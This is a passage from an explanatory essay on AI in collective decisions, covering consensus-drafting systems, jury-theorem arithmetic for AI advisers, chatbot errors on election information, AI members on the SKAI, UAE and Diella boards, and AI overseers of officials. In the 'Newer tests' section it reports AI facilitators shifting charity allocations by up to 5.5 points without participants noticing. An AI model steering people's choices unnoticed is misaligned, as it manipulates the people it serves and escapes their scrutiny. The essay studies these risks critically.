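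Their alternative is the proportional veto core, which applies the minority test from the section on voting rules to drafts. Members can together block a draft if they all prefer enough of the same other drafts to it, and the fewer members there are, the more drafts they need. Even 2% of the members could block the insult, because they need to prefer more than 98% of the drafts to it and they prefer 99%. In a group of five choosing among 16 drafts, two members could block the proposed winner if they both preferred the same ten drafts to it, because they are 40% of the group and ten is more than 60% of the drafts.

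Chooi and colleagues designed an efficient way to find a draft that nearly meets this standard when the number of possible drafts is unlimited. In tests with simulated preferences, the Schulze method and plurality sometimes picked drafts that fell well short. Statements that a language model wrote to find common ground did well, unless the model was poorly matched to the population.

The veto depends on which drafts the model tends to write. If nearly all the drafts favour the majority, a minority can't block any of them, because it won't find enough others that it likes better. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the people involved would have to find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable.

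*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) proposes building in fairness as the statement is written, by treating the choice of each word or part of a word as a group decision, instead of voting on finished drafts.

### A short list that represents everyone

In some disagreements, no single compromise statement can honestly represent every side. Fish and colleagues therefore use language models to write several statements, each representing an equal share of the population. They call the wider approach generative social choice.

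If the authority wanted five statements for its 55 stakeholders, each would represent 11 people. The list would satisfy balanced justified representation if the authority could assign 11 people to each statement without giving any group of 11 or more a valid complaint. A group has a valid complaint if all its members would rate some other statement at or above a certain level, and each rates their assigned statement below that level. If the 12 people who favour the private note would all rate a statement defending it at 5 out of 6, but each is assigned a statement they rate at 3 or lower, the list fails. The ten people who put the published warning first are one too few to have a valid complaint.

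A simple process avoids such complaints. It finds a statement and 11 people for whom the least satisfied of the 11 is as satisfied as possible, adds the statement to the list, sets those people aside, and repeats these steps with everyone else. Suppose a group of 11 could still complain. When the process set aside the first member of that group, the whole group was still available, so the process could have chosen the statement they all wanted. The statement it did choose must have satisfied all 11 people it set aside at least as well. That member was one of them and so has no complaint.

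This proof assumes that the language model can write the best possible statement for any set of people and perfectly predict how much any person would like any statement. The model must also read enough opinions at once. Fish and colleagues proved that for a list of five statements, no process can guarantee representation if the model can read at most 16% of the population's opinions at a time. But their proof relies on contrived opinions. If opinions have a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility in Qiu's work on sampling, random samples are enough, and the sample size needed doesn't depend on the size of the population.

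In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents about abortion and used GPT-4o to produce five statements. Three favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of hardship. The researchers then assigned 20 people from a new sample of 100 to each statement, choosing the assignment that gave the highest average rating. In the new sample, 84 people felt that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

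A plain request to GPT-4o for five representative statements did almost as well, with 78 people in the top two categories and three below "well". The lists differed more in possible complaints. At most five people would have preferred a given statement from GPT-4o's list to the researchers' list, and at most nine would have preferred one from the researchers' list to GPT-4o's. Both groups were well short of the 20 people needed for a valid complaint. For important decisions, the researchers recommend letting participants vote on one another's statements alongside the AI's, and rejecting the list if one of those statements leads to a valid complaint.

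*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) shows how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If the model's predicted ratings can be wrong by one level, the guarantee weakens by two levels. If it finds statements with only 80% of the possible support, a group must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large to have a valid complaint, which means 14 stakeholders instead of 11. The paper also proves that no process can do much better with the same errors.

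Boehmer and colleagues also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would be misleading, so the larger group should get 90% of the words. They tested the method on patients' drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It scored 3.4 to 3.9 on a six-point scale, against 2.5 to 3.3 for simpler methods. But GPT-4o both wrote the statements and scored them, and nobody asked the patients or residents whether they felt represented.

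### Objections to AI mediation

Participants may trust the Habermas Machine because they think it is objective, a concern Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that this trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method, and they want more research on how it affects the outcome. Such trust could have influenced the comparison with human mediators if participants guessed which statement the machine wrote. It doesn't explain why they preferred drafts that used their criticisms, since the machine wrote both versions. Researchers could measure the effect by showing different people the same statement, labeled as written by either a human or the machine.

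Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the theory of democracy behind the system. For Habermas, people must be open to agreement when they argue, but they don't have to reach it. The machine always produces a statement, so a group can't conclude that its views are irreconcilable. Its members write in private and never have to defend their reasons to each other. The designers also chose the topics by having an AI system generate questions and removing those likely to provoke offensive comments.

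Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a disagreement, for example by recording that the group agrees on one point but not another. People may also accept a text as a basis for further talks without believing all of it. This answers part of the objection if the system writes such statements when a group is divided. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that groups could choose their own topics. He also calls the machine's approach to fairness utilitarian, but that description fits a 2022 predecessor, which added up predicted agreement, better than the 2024 system, which combines rankings. His point about private participation is harder to answer, because members can't question each other unless the procedure changes.

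The philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a related criticism in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*. The experiments measured support for statements but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other, so the machine might find compromise wording without resolving the conflict. Private mediation can help, for example by letting a junior procurement officer criticise a draft without contradicting her boss in public, but it seems better suited to writing a document than to repairing relations between people who must keep working together.

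People can also agree on a text without agreeing on a decision. All 55 stakeholders could endorse "The authority should respond to suspicious tenders quickly and fairly", but that statement is compatible with all five policies. In the UK results, participants strongly endorsed the group statements, but after mediation more than 60% of groups still had members on both sides of the question or undecided. Tessler and colleagues intend the machine's statements as proposals for people to revise or reject, not as binding policy. The authority could use the machine to draft a sixth policy, but should then put that policy to a vote against the other five.

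### Newer tests

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested AI systems that joined a live text discussion. They put 879 people into groups of three, which had five minutes per round to discuss how to divide money among three charities. The charities received $7,200 in total, and groups that agreed more had more influence on how it was divided. One study compared three language models, and the other compared two styles of facilitation against having no facilitator.

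The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. Their main reason was that the discussion felt more inclusive, although neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where this happened, so satisfaction surveys would not have revealed the steering.

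These results show that adding a general-purpose chatbot to a short meeting may not bring the same benefits as in the UK experiments. They don't contradict those experiments, which used a specially trained system, private opinions and more time.

Helping a minority speak can also backfire. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in groups where some members had more power than others. Dissenters took part more when an AI system passed on their messages, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. When the AI system produced its own counterarguments instead, satisfaction improved and the discussion became more balanced.

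*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A statement that every participant accepts could therefore leave out the views of the people who most distrust the process.

Participants still have to read drafts and write criticisms, however quickly the AI works. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system meant to reduce this work by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would make much larger groups practical, but if only the representatives hear the other side, the people they represent have no reason to change their minds.

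### Signs that a drafted consensus is false

Before the authority relies on a statement that its stakeholders have endorsed, it should look for these signs:

- The statement fits several policies that people disagree about. The authority can ask each person which of the policies the statement supports. If auditors answer D and suppliers answer B, they have agreed on words only.
- It gives no reasons or is too vague to act on. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, scored students' policy proposals on how specific they were, how well they justified their position and whether they acknowledged other views. The same scoring would work for an AI system's drafts.
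- Support is high on average but low in one group. Ten suppliers who reject a statement that the other 45 people accept would barely affect the average.
- The criticisms changed nothing important. Someone should compare the two versions and list the objections that the final text ignores.
- Another run gives a different answer. If the system can write two equally popular statements that point to different policies, whoever picks the draft also picks the policy.
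- Nobody can trace a claim to a participant. A sentence that matches none of the submitted opinions may be a useful new idea or an invention, and the participants should know that the machine added it.
- People endorse the statement but not what it would cost them. A supplier may support "independent checks" until she learns that each check would delay payment by three weeks. The authority should therefore state the costs in the draft and ask for endorsement again.

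## Taking advice from AI before a vote

Suppose the regional authority appoints a panel of eleven people to decide by majority vote whether suspicious tenders are honest. Each member is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, so the majority is right about 75% of the time. The authority then buys an AI adviser that is right 70% of the time and shows its verdict to all eleven before they vote. If they all follow it, each member becomes more accurate, but the panel's accuracy falls to 70%.

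### How a better adviser can produce worse decisions

Condorcet's jury theorem, which appeared earlier as an argument for consulting a crowd, explains this result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, the theorem assumes that every member has the same probability *p* of being right, above 50%, and that knowing whether one member is right tells you nothing about the others. Majority votes between two options then become more reliable as the group grows (in odd numbers), approaching 100%. A panel of eleven is right when at least six members are, which has the probability

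C(11, 6) *p*⁶(1 − *p*)⁵ + C(11, 7) *p*⁷(1 − *p*)⁴ + … + C(11, 11) *p*¹¹

where C(11, 6) is the number of ways to pick six people out of eleven. With *p* = 0.6, this comes to 75.3%.

If all eleven members follow the adviser, the panel is right only when the adviser is, which is 70% of the time. Members could previously outvote a colleague's mistake because they tended to make mistakes on different files, but they can't do that when they all make the same one.

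An adviser that everyone follows therefore has to be right more than 75.3% of the time to improve this panel's decisions. Larger groups need a better adviser, because a panel of 101 independent members, each right 60% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time without advice.

### How much following a group can bear

Real members would follow the adviser on some files and not on others. Jury theorists study this partial reliance with the opinion leader model, in which each member adopts the leader's answer with a fixed probability and otherwise votes independently. The table applies the model to the authority's adviser.

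| How often each member follows the adviser | Each member is right | Panel of 11 is right | A huge panel approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 75.3% | 100% |
| 10% of the time | 61% | 76.6% | 100% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 75.5% | 70% |
| 50% | 65% | 71.5% | 70% |
| Always | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The panel of eleven does better if its members occasionally follow the adviser, but the benefit disappears once they follow it about 25% of the time. A very large panel gains less from following the adviser and can lose more. When the adviser is wrong, a member who follows it with probability *π* is right with probability 0.6 × (1 − *π*), which is above 50% only if *π* is below 1/6. If *π* is higher than that, the majority will probably be wrong whenever the adviser is, however many people vote.

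*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a more general limit of Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is how much more likely members are, on their own, to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. For the authority's panel, Δ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the limit is again 1/6. Karge also shows that if the adviser is only as accurate as the members, the correlation between any two members' votes is *π*². At the limit that is 1/36, or about 0.03, which would be easy to miss in a real committee's records.

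The panel does best if it keeps its own judgments separate from the adviser's. Suppose the members vote before they see the advice, and the authority then counts the adviser's answer as two extra votes out of 13. Two is about the right weight, because two agreeing members shift the odds by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the adviser shifts them by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The decision is right if at least five members are right when the adviser is right, which happens 90.1% of the time, or at least seven when the adviser is wrong, which happens 53.3% of the time. Overall, the decision is right 0.7 × 90.1% + 0.3 × 53.3% = 79.0% of the time, better than either the panel or the adviser alone.

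All these figures assume that members' own judgments are independent, which is optimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a secret ballot doesn't ensure this, because voters often share evidence and ways of thinking. If all eleven read the same misleading invoice, many of them will make the same mistake even without AI advice. The panel's own accuracy would then be below 75.3%, and an adviser with access to different evidence could be more useful than the table indicates.

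The theorem doesn't cover questions without a correct answer. On those questions, the danger is that eleven votes appear to express the panel's values when they mostly reflect the adviser's.

### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

The damage an adviser can do depends on how readily people follow it. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw several AI advisers' answers conformed less when one adviser dissented, but were confused by wider disagreement. It also cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated related pieces of evidence as independent. People who make that mistake will give too much weight to agreement among several advisers.

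*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) cites research finding that AI can increase scientists' output while narrowing the range of questions they collectively explore. This is only indirect evidence about how AI would affect the authority's panel, because choosing a research topic is quite different from judging a tender.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared mistakes among models more directly by comparing the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random choice would have produced. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

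Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for the models' accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. An institution that picks the three best models may therefore get three that make much the same mistakes.

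Shared errors also matter when many institutions take similar advice. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each firm interview its favourite quarter of the applicants. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a qualified applicant whom the models undervalued would have had few other places to try. A supplier could face the same difficulty if neighbouring authorities all used similar models to look for suspicious bids.

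### Chatbots as advisers to voters

Voters can also share an AI adviser. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 US adults, in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Fewer had used or planned to use it to find out how to vote (12%) or to decide whom to vote for (10%).

Some voters use chatbots in place of their own research. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes one who did so because he had neither the time nor the desire to do the research he once did. In the opinion leader model, he has moved towards the bottom of the table.

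Mistakes about how to vote are the easiest to measure, because officials publish the correct answers. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, using common Google searches about voting and about candidates in 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers about voting rules were wrong or outdated. The testers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained an error, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

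Other tests also found frequent errors, though their figures aren't directly comparable:

- ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) rated 29% of answers to general English questions as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% as potentially misleading. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.
- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error.
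- For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026), Schaul and Duncan of The Washington Post analysed more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots, covering addresses in every US county. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

Schaul and Duncan traced many of the errors to websites that seemed to be partly AI-written. Two chatbots that use the same bad website can give the same wrong answer even if their underlying models have little in common, so a voter who checks one against the other may be falsely reassured.

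A wrong deadline can make someone miss the vote, and other voters can't correct that the way jurors can outvote a mistaken colleague. Such errors deprive people of their votes even when they affect all sides equally, though the result may then stay the same. They may also affect some groups more than others. In the seven-chatbot test, the same questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time in Spanish and 14% of the time in English.

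An AI's influence on people's choices is harder to assess than its factual accuracy. Even a small effect could decide a close race. Suppose 10% of voters consult AI about whom to choose, and it moves one in twenty of them from candidate A to candidate B. That is 0.5% of all voters, but the margin changes by one percentage point because each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B.

That calculation assumes the advice favours the same candidate for everyone. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports on researchers studying how chatbots' answers about elections differ between users. They thought it was too early to say whether chatbots are systematically biased. If the differences between answers were random, much of their effect on the result would cancel out. If chatbots told people what they already wanted to hear, the result might not change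 much either, but voters would learn less than they thought.

Users may not notice when an AI system influences them, as the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues suggested. Deliberate use of AI to change voters' values would be a more serious problem and would need separate protections.

### How an institution can take advice

The simplest precaution is to record votes before anyone sees the advice. Törnberg similarly proposes that AI systems reviewing scientific papers submit their assessments before seeing each other's. His argument is theoretical, and people may behave differently from AI reviewers. But the arithmetic strongly supports the idea for factual questions, and it is easy to try. If the panel splits 6–5 before the advice and votes 11–0 afterwards, the authority knows that the unanimity came from the adviser. It could ask those who switched which fact changed their minds,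 and later check whether the first or second votes were right more often.

This works only if members haven't already asked a chatbot at home. The authority could ask them to disclose any AI they used, though it would have to rely on their honesty.

The evidence better supports using several models to find doubtful cases than using them to decide those cases. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6% of them. A dissenting model would therefore often have been a useful reason to look again.

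A large set of advisers, however, will often disagree even when the majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two will dissent about 61% of the time. The size of the majority is more informative than whether anyone disagrees. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, an 8–6 majority is right with probability 84.5%, compared with 93.8% for a majority of unknown size. Real models' errors overlap, so their agreement is less reliable than these figures suggest.

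The authority should probably start with two or three models from different companies, test them on old tenders whose outcomes it knows, and choose a combination whose mistakes differ. It shouldn't let one model grade another in that test. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, partly because they accept wrong answers they would also have given.

An adviser could also provide arguments without a recommendation. Members can check an argument against what they know, but they can do little with a bare verdict except accept or reject it. For example, a member who knows why a local supplier charges more in winter can discount the adviser's point about an unusual price and still use the rest of its analysis. Providing arguments doesn't guarantee independent votes, though. If every member reads the same three arguments in the same order, the selection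 can steer the vote just as a recommendation would. To reduce this risk, different members could receive arguments from different models and compare them only after recording a first vote.

Finally, the institution can limit which questions it puts to the adviser. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes one version, in which ChatGPT draws US voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with election officials. ChatGPT's lower error rate in the seven-chatbot test is consistent with a benefit from this arrangement, but the test didn't isolate its effect. Schaul and Duncan found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with suppliers of trusted election information hadn't prevented significant errors. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a more direct test, still planned, that would compare general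 models with VoteMate, an assistant built for voters.

The tender panel could usefully ask the adviser only for information that a member can verify, such as earlier prices, links between bidders and requirements that only one company can meet. The members would then decide for themselves whether the evidence shows that the tender was rigged, and how strong it must be before they stop a contract. The threshold depends on how they weigh a false accusation against a missed fraud.

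## Giving an AI system a board seat or the task of overseeing officials

The tender panel can ignore its AI adviser, which has no vote and can't stop a contract. A state fund in Kazakhstan and the governments of the United Arab Emirates and Albania have gone further by giving AI systems a place on a board or in a cabinet. There is little public evidence so far that any of the three systems has changed a decision.

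### SKAI's seat on a board of eight

SKAI counts as a board member at Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The fund's *Board of Directors* gives the number of board members as eight and lists seven people and SKAI, which joined on 26 September 2025. Another director had left the day before, and the next person joined on 20 December, so for almost three months the board seems to have consisted of six people and SKAI.

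The fund introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" but doesn't count it among the board's four independent directors, who make up 50% of the eight members. Counting SKAI as independent would raise the share to 62.5%, above the 60% maximum recommended by the fund's governance code.

It is much less clear how SKAI votes. When Samruk-Kazyna announced the appointment, it mentioned voting rights but no procedure for using them. Somebody has to choose which papers the system reads, put the motion to it and record its answer. If two wordings of the same motion produce different answers, somebody also has to decide which answer counts as the vote. A person who controlled these steps could have a second vote without anyone noticing.

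The section on SKAI in Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* states that the system took part in six board meetings, but doesn't mention any motion that it supported or opposed. At the first meeting, SKAI supplied the purchasing figures described earlier and forecast that the fund would comfortably exceed its purchasing plan for the year, partly because of a locomotive deal.

The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan published figures from that meeting showing 7,227 contracts with 497 domestic producers in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. Several producers may have shared a contract, which would explain why there were fewer contracts than producers in the earlier period. But a seventeenfold increase in contracts while spending rose by 75% looks more like a mistake or a change in how the fund counts contracts than real growth. The increase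 deserved a question, but the published account doesn't mention anyone asking about it.

SKAI may also have a conflict of interest. Directors at the fund must declare conflicts and can't vote on matters where they have one. SKAI runs on a supercomputer at Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio. A human director who depended on Kazakhtelecom to do his job would probably have to abstain from voting on its budget. The fund also plans to merge its AI assistants for procurement, finance, investments and four other areas into a single SKAI assistant. If the board member is part of that system, the staff the board supervises will maintain one of the board's members.

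### One adviser for every federal board

The United Arab Emirates gave its National Artificial Intelligence System a wider role, without a vote. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, the system is an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies, and is supposed to analyse their decisions immediately, give technical advice and make their policies more efficient. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes this role in the present tense but gives no example of the system's advice.

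Using the same AI adviser across public bodies weakens the checks they provide on one another. Suppose a state company's board approves a desalination plant after the system underestimates its maintenance costs. The cabinet's review would normally provide a second opinion, but if the cabinet consults the same system, it could easily get the same underestimate. The government could reduce this risk by using a different model for reviews, although models from different companies also share many errors.

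### How an extra vote shifts power

An AI member can change how much power the human members have, even if it adds nothing useful to the discussion. On a board of seven people that decides by majority, a motion needs four votes. A member is decisive if the motion passes with her vote and fails without it, which happens when the other six split three to three. Those six can vote in 64 ways, and 20 of those are even splits, so each member is decisive in 20 of 64 cases. Social choice theorists call this share the Banzhaf measure, after the American lawyer John Banzhaf.

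Now add an AI member that always votes like the chair, and require five of the eight votes. The chair effectively has two votes:

- With the chair's support, a motion needs three of the other six people. Without it, the motion needs five.
- The chair is therefore decisive when three or four of the others are in favour, which happens in 20 + 15 = 35 of 64 cases.
- Any other member is decisive when exactly four of the remaining seven votes are in favour. Either the chair and the AI member support the motion along with two of the other five people (10 cases), or they oppose it and four of the five support it (5 cases). That makes 15 of 64.

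The chair is now decisive more than twice as often as anyone else. The result also depends on whether the AI member is added to the board or replaces a person, and on what happens in a tie.

| Board | Votes needed | Chair is decisive | Each other person is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven people | 4 of 7 | 31% | 31% |
| Seven people and an AI member that votes independently | 5 of 8 | 27% | 27% |
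| Seven people and an AI member that follows the chair | 5 of 8 | 55% | 23% |
| The same board, but the chair breaks ties | 4 of 8 with the chair, otherwise 5 | 78% | 16% |
| Six people and an AI member that follows the chair | 4 of 7 | 63% | 25% |

These figures treat every combination of votes as equally likely. Real directors often agree, and then nobody is decisive. The Banzhaf measure describes each member's power under the rules before anyone knows the motion, which is what a government should care about when it designs a board.

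No published account suggests that SKAI follows the board's chair, Kazakhstan's prime minister. But an AI member could do so without anyone intending it, for instance if the chair's office writes the papers it reads. An AI member could also follow earlier boards. SKAI can read old board decisions, and if it voted in line with them, past majorities would in effect have a vote on whether to abandon their own policies.

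An AI adviser without a vote can still decide outcomes. If two people on a seven-person board always follow its advice, their two votes are decisive in 20 of the 32 ways the other five members can vote, or 63%. That is twice as often as one member's vote would be if all seven voted independently. The UAE's advisory system could therefore have more power than a voting member, depending on how many ministers and directors defer to it.

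A board seems to gain little by giving an AI system a vote. Directors can use the system's analysis without giving it a vote, and its vote makes it harder to tell who was responsible for a close decision. The case would be different if the system had interests that deserved representation, but none of these governments has given that reason for appointing one.

### Diella's promised and actual powers

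Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made the most ambitious promise of the three, that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". When he presented Diella on 11 September 2025, its main task was to assess every bid for a public contract independently, according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025).

The president's decree four days later gave Diella no such power. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree left Diella off the list of ministers and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. A month after the announcement, Diella was still answering simple questions on e-Albania, the government's public services website. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot", and the government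 had not explained what data it was trained on or who supervised it.

Diella's appointment also led to two legal disputes:

- The opposition Democratic Party announced that it would challenge the decree in the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. The party's leader, Sali Berisha, accused the president of seriously violating the constitution.
- The actor Anila Bisha sued over her face and voice, which the government used for the avatar. As Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reports, Bisha had agreed to their use for one year in the website's assistant and says nobody told her about the ministerial role. She asked for €1 million in damages. The government rejects her claim.

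A more serious problem for Diella as an anti-corruption tool is that AKSHI, the state agency that built it, is under criminal investigation. In December 2025 a court put some of its senior officials under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Courts have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Nobody had been indicted by August 2026, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. In October the former director was still under investigation, but Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reports that the High Court had replaced her house arrest with a travel ban and a requirement to report to police twice a month.

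These are accusations that a court may reject, but they show why it matters who maintains an overseer. AKSHI runs the state's IT systems and buys much of what they need, so if it maintained a procurement overseer, that system would have to check AKSHI's own tenders. Anyone who could edit the system could make it overlook those tenders.

The case shows how much an overseer can miss if it reads only documents. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of AKSHI's tenders. The files would have shown only that a company had dropped its appeals, which companies do for many ordinary reasons.

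### Albania's plans in autumn 2026

Fourteen months after Rama's promise, the procurement system that Diella is supposed to supervise did not yet exist. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that Rama presented a new model for centralised purchasing on 17 November 2026. In his speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said the government was ready to start building the electronic system. Diella would supervise the writing of technical requirements, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. It would also collect information about each company from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to gather the documents themselves.

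On 7 October, Koha Jonë's *Ibrahimaj* (2026) reported that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, expected AI to enter public procurement that autumn. But the government's own account, in the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as autumn of the following year. The later date seems more realistic because nobody had started to build the system by November.

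Accounts of Diella's future authority also differ. In its summary of the November speech, the government promises that people will continue to make the decisions. Earlier that month, the headline of 24 Orë's *Rama* described Rama's aim as procurement carried out entirely through AI. Both could be true if an official signs off at the end, but then people's actual control would depend heavily on how often that official refuses.

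Diella appeared in a video message presenting the new model, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama announced that a second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella in the new system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

His speech did provide some useful figures for judging the system later. Contracts negotiated directly, without open competition, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. Diella didn't cause these results, because they came before the new system. If the system works, some of the figures should improve further, but officials could also improve them artificially, for example by arranging for a second company to submit a hopeless bid.

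### Using AI systems to oversee leaders

Rama presented Diella as a check on the officials who award contracts. Ozzie Gooen, a researcher on forecasting and tools for better reasoning, has proposed more broadly that AI systems should oversee leaders. In the regional authority, for example, such a system might compare the head's decisions with the rules on gifts, family businesses and emergency contracts, and alert an outside body when something looked wrong.

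Using an AI system to oversee officials addresses several weaknesses in human oversight. Auditors can read only a sample of the files, while an AI system could read all of them. Auditors may also hope for a promotion from the people they are investigating. And a leader may have good reasons to keep a negotiation secret from a human inspector, who could leak it. A well-secured AI system could read the confidential papers and tell an outside body only whether they showed a breach of a specific rule. Honest leaders might welcome this, since they could prove that they had followed the rules and still keep the papers confidential.

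The most obvious difficulty is that leaders usually control the institution's computers. In Albania, the decree made the prime minister responsible for the virtual minister that was supposed to keep the prime minister's own government honest. An overseer is more credible if the leader can't choose its developer, change its instructions or cut off its data. For the authority, the regional parliament could commission the system, the audit office could run it, and any interruption could require a court's approval. Sending each alert to several bodies at once would also help, because the leader would have to silence all of them.

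Leaders can also move their misconduct to places the system doesn't monitor. If it reads emails, a corrupt official can make arrangements in person. But a rigged contract eventually has to appear in the accounts, so an overseer that follows money and contracts seems more promising than one that reads private messages. It also does less harm to honest officials, who may stop giving frank advice if they think a machine is examining every sentence.

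Whoever can adjust an AI overseer could make it issue a stream of alerts about a political opponent just before an election. Publishing the rules it checks would make this abuse harder, as would requiring every alert to cite evidence that a human can examine. Even then, people who trust a machine's accusation more than a rival's could take an ordinary false alarm as proof of guilt.

The proposal looks strongest when the rule is specific, the evidence is in records that the leader can't easily change, and the system only raises an alarm. It looks much weaker for judging whether a leader is wise or acts in the public interest, because people disagree about those questions.

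### When an institution needs fewer people

An AI overseer adds one check on leaders, but it may lead an institution to remove others, such as the officials whose cooperation a corrupt leader needs. Officials write a contract's requirements, compare the bids and approve the payments, and any of them can refuse, resign or call a journalist.

Suppose ten employees handle each tender, and each has a 5% chance of reporting a fraud, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The authority then replaces eight of them with an AI system that catches 90% of frauds. Together with the two remaining employees, the system raises the chance of detection to 91%. If someone switches the system off, the chance falls to about 10%.

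| | System working | System switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Ten employees, no AI system | 40% | 40% |
| Two employees and the AI system | 91% | 10% |
| Ten employees and the AI system | 94% | 40% |

With these invented numbers, replacing the eight employees exposes more fraud overall unless someone disables the system in more than about 63% of cases. But leaders are best able to disable it, so the protection would fail mostly in cases involving them. Keeping the eight employees barely improves detection while the system works, but makes detection four times as likely when the system is off. An authority that wants to save money should therefore be especially reluctant to cut staff who could notice misconduct by its leaders.

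The same worry applies to whole societies, where it is often called gradual disempowerment. Governments have needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, which has given the public some leverage between elections. A ruler who ignores a lost vote may face strikes and officials who won't carry out orders. If AI systems did most of this work, people might keep their right to vote but lose some of the power that makes leaders respect the result.

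Courts, elections and a free press rely on people to enforce their decisions, though they don't disappear just because a ministry needs fewer clerks. A rich society could also treat its citizens well even if it didn't need their labour. In DW's report, Artan Fuga, a member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, objects to the suggestion that parliament no longer has to control the government because "pure intelligence can do it all". An AI overseer should give parliament better evidence, and parliament should still have to act on it.

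### Choosing how often the alarm goes off

The regional authority also has to decide how suspicious a tender must look before its system raises an alarm.

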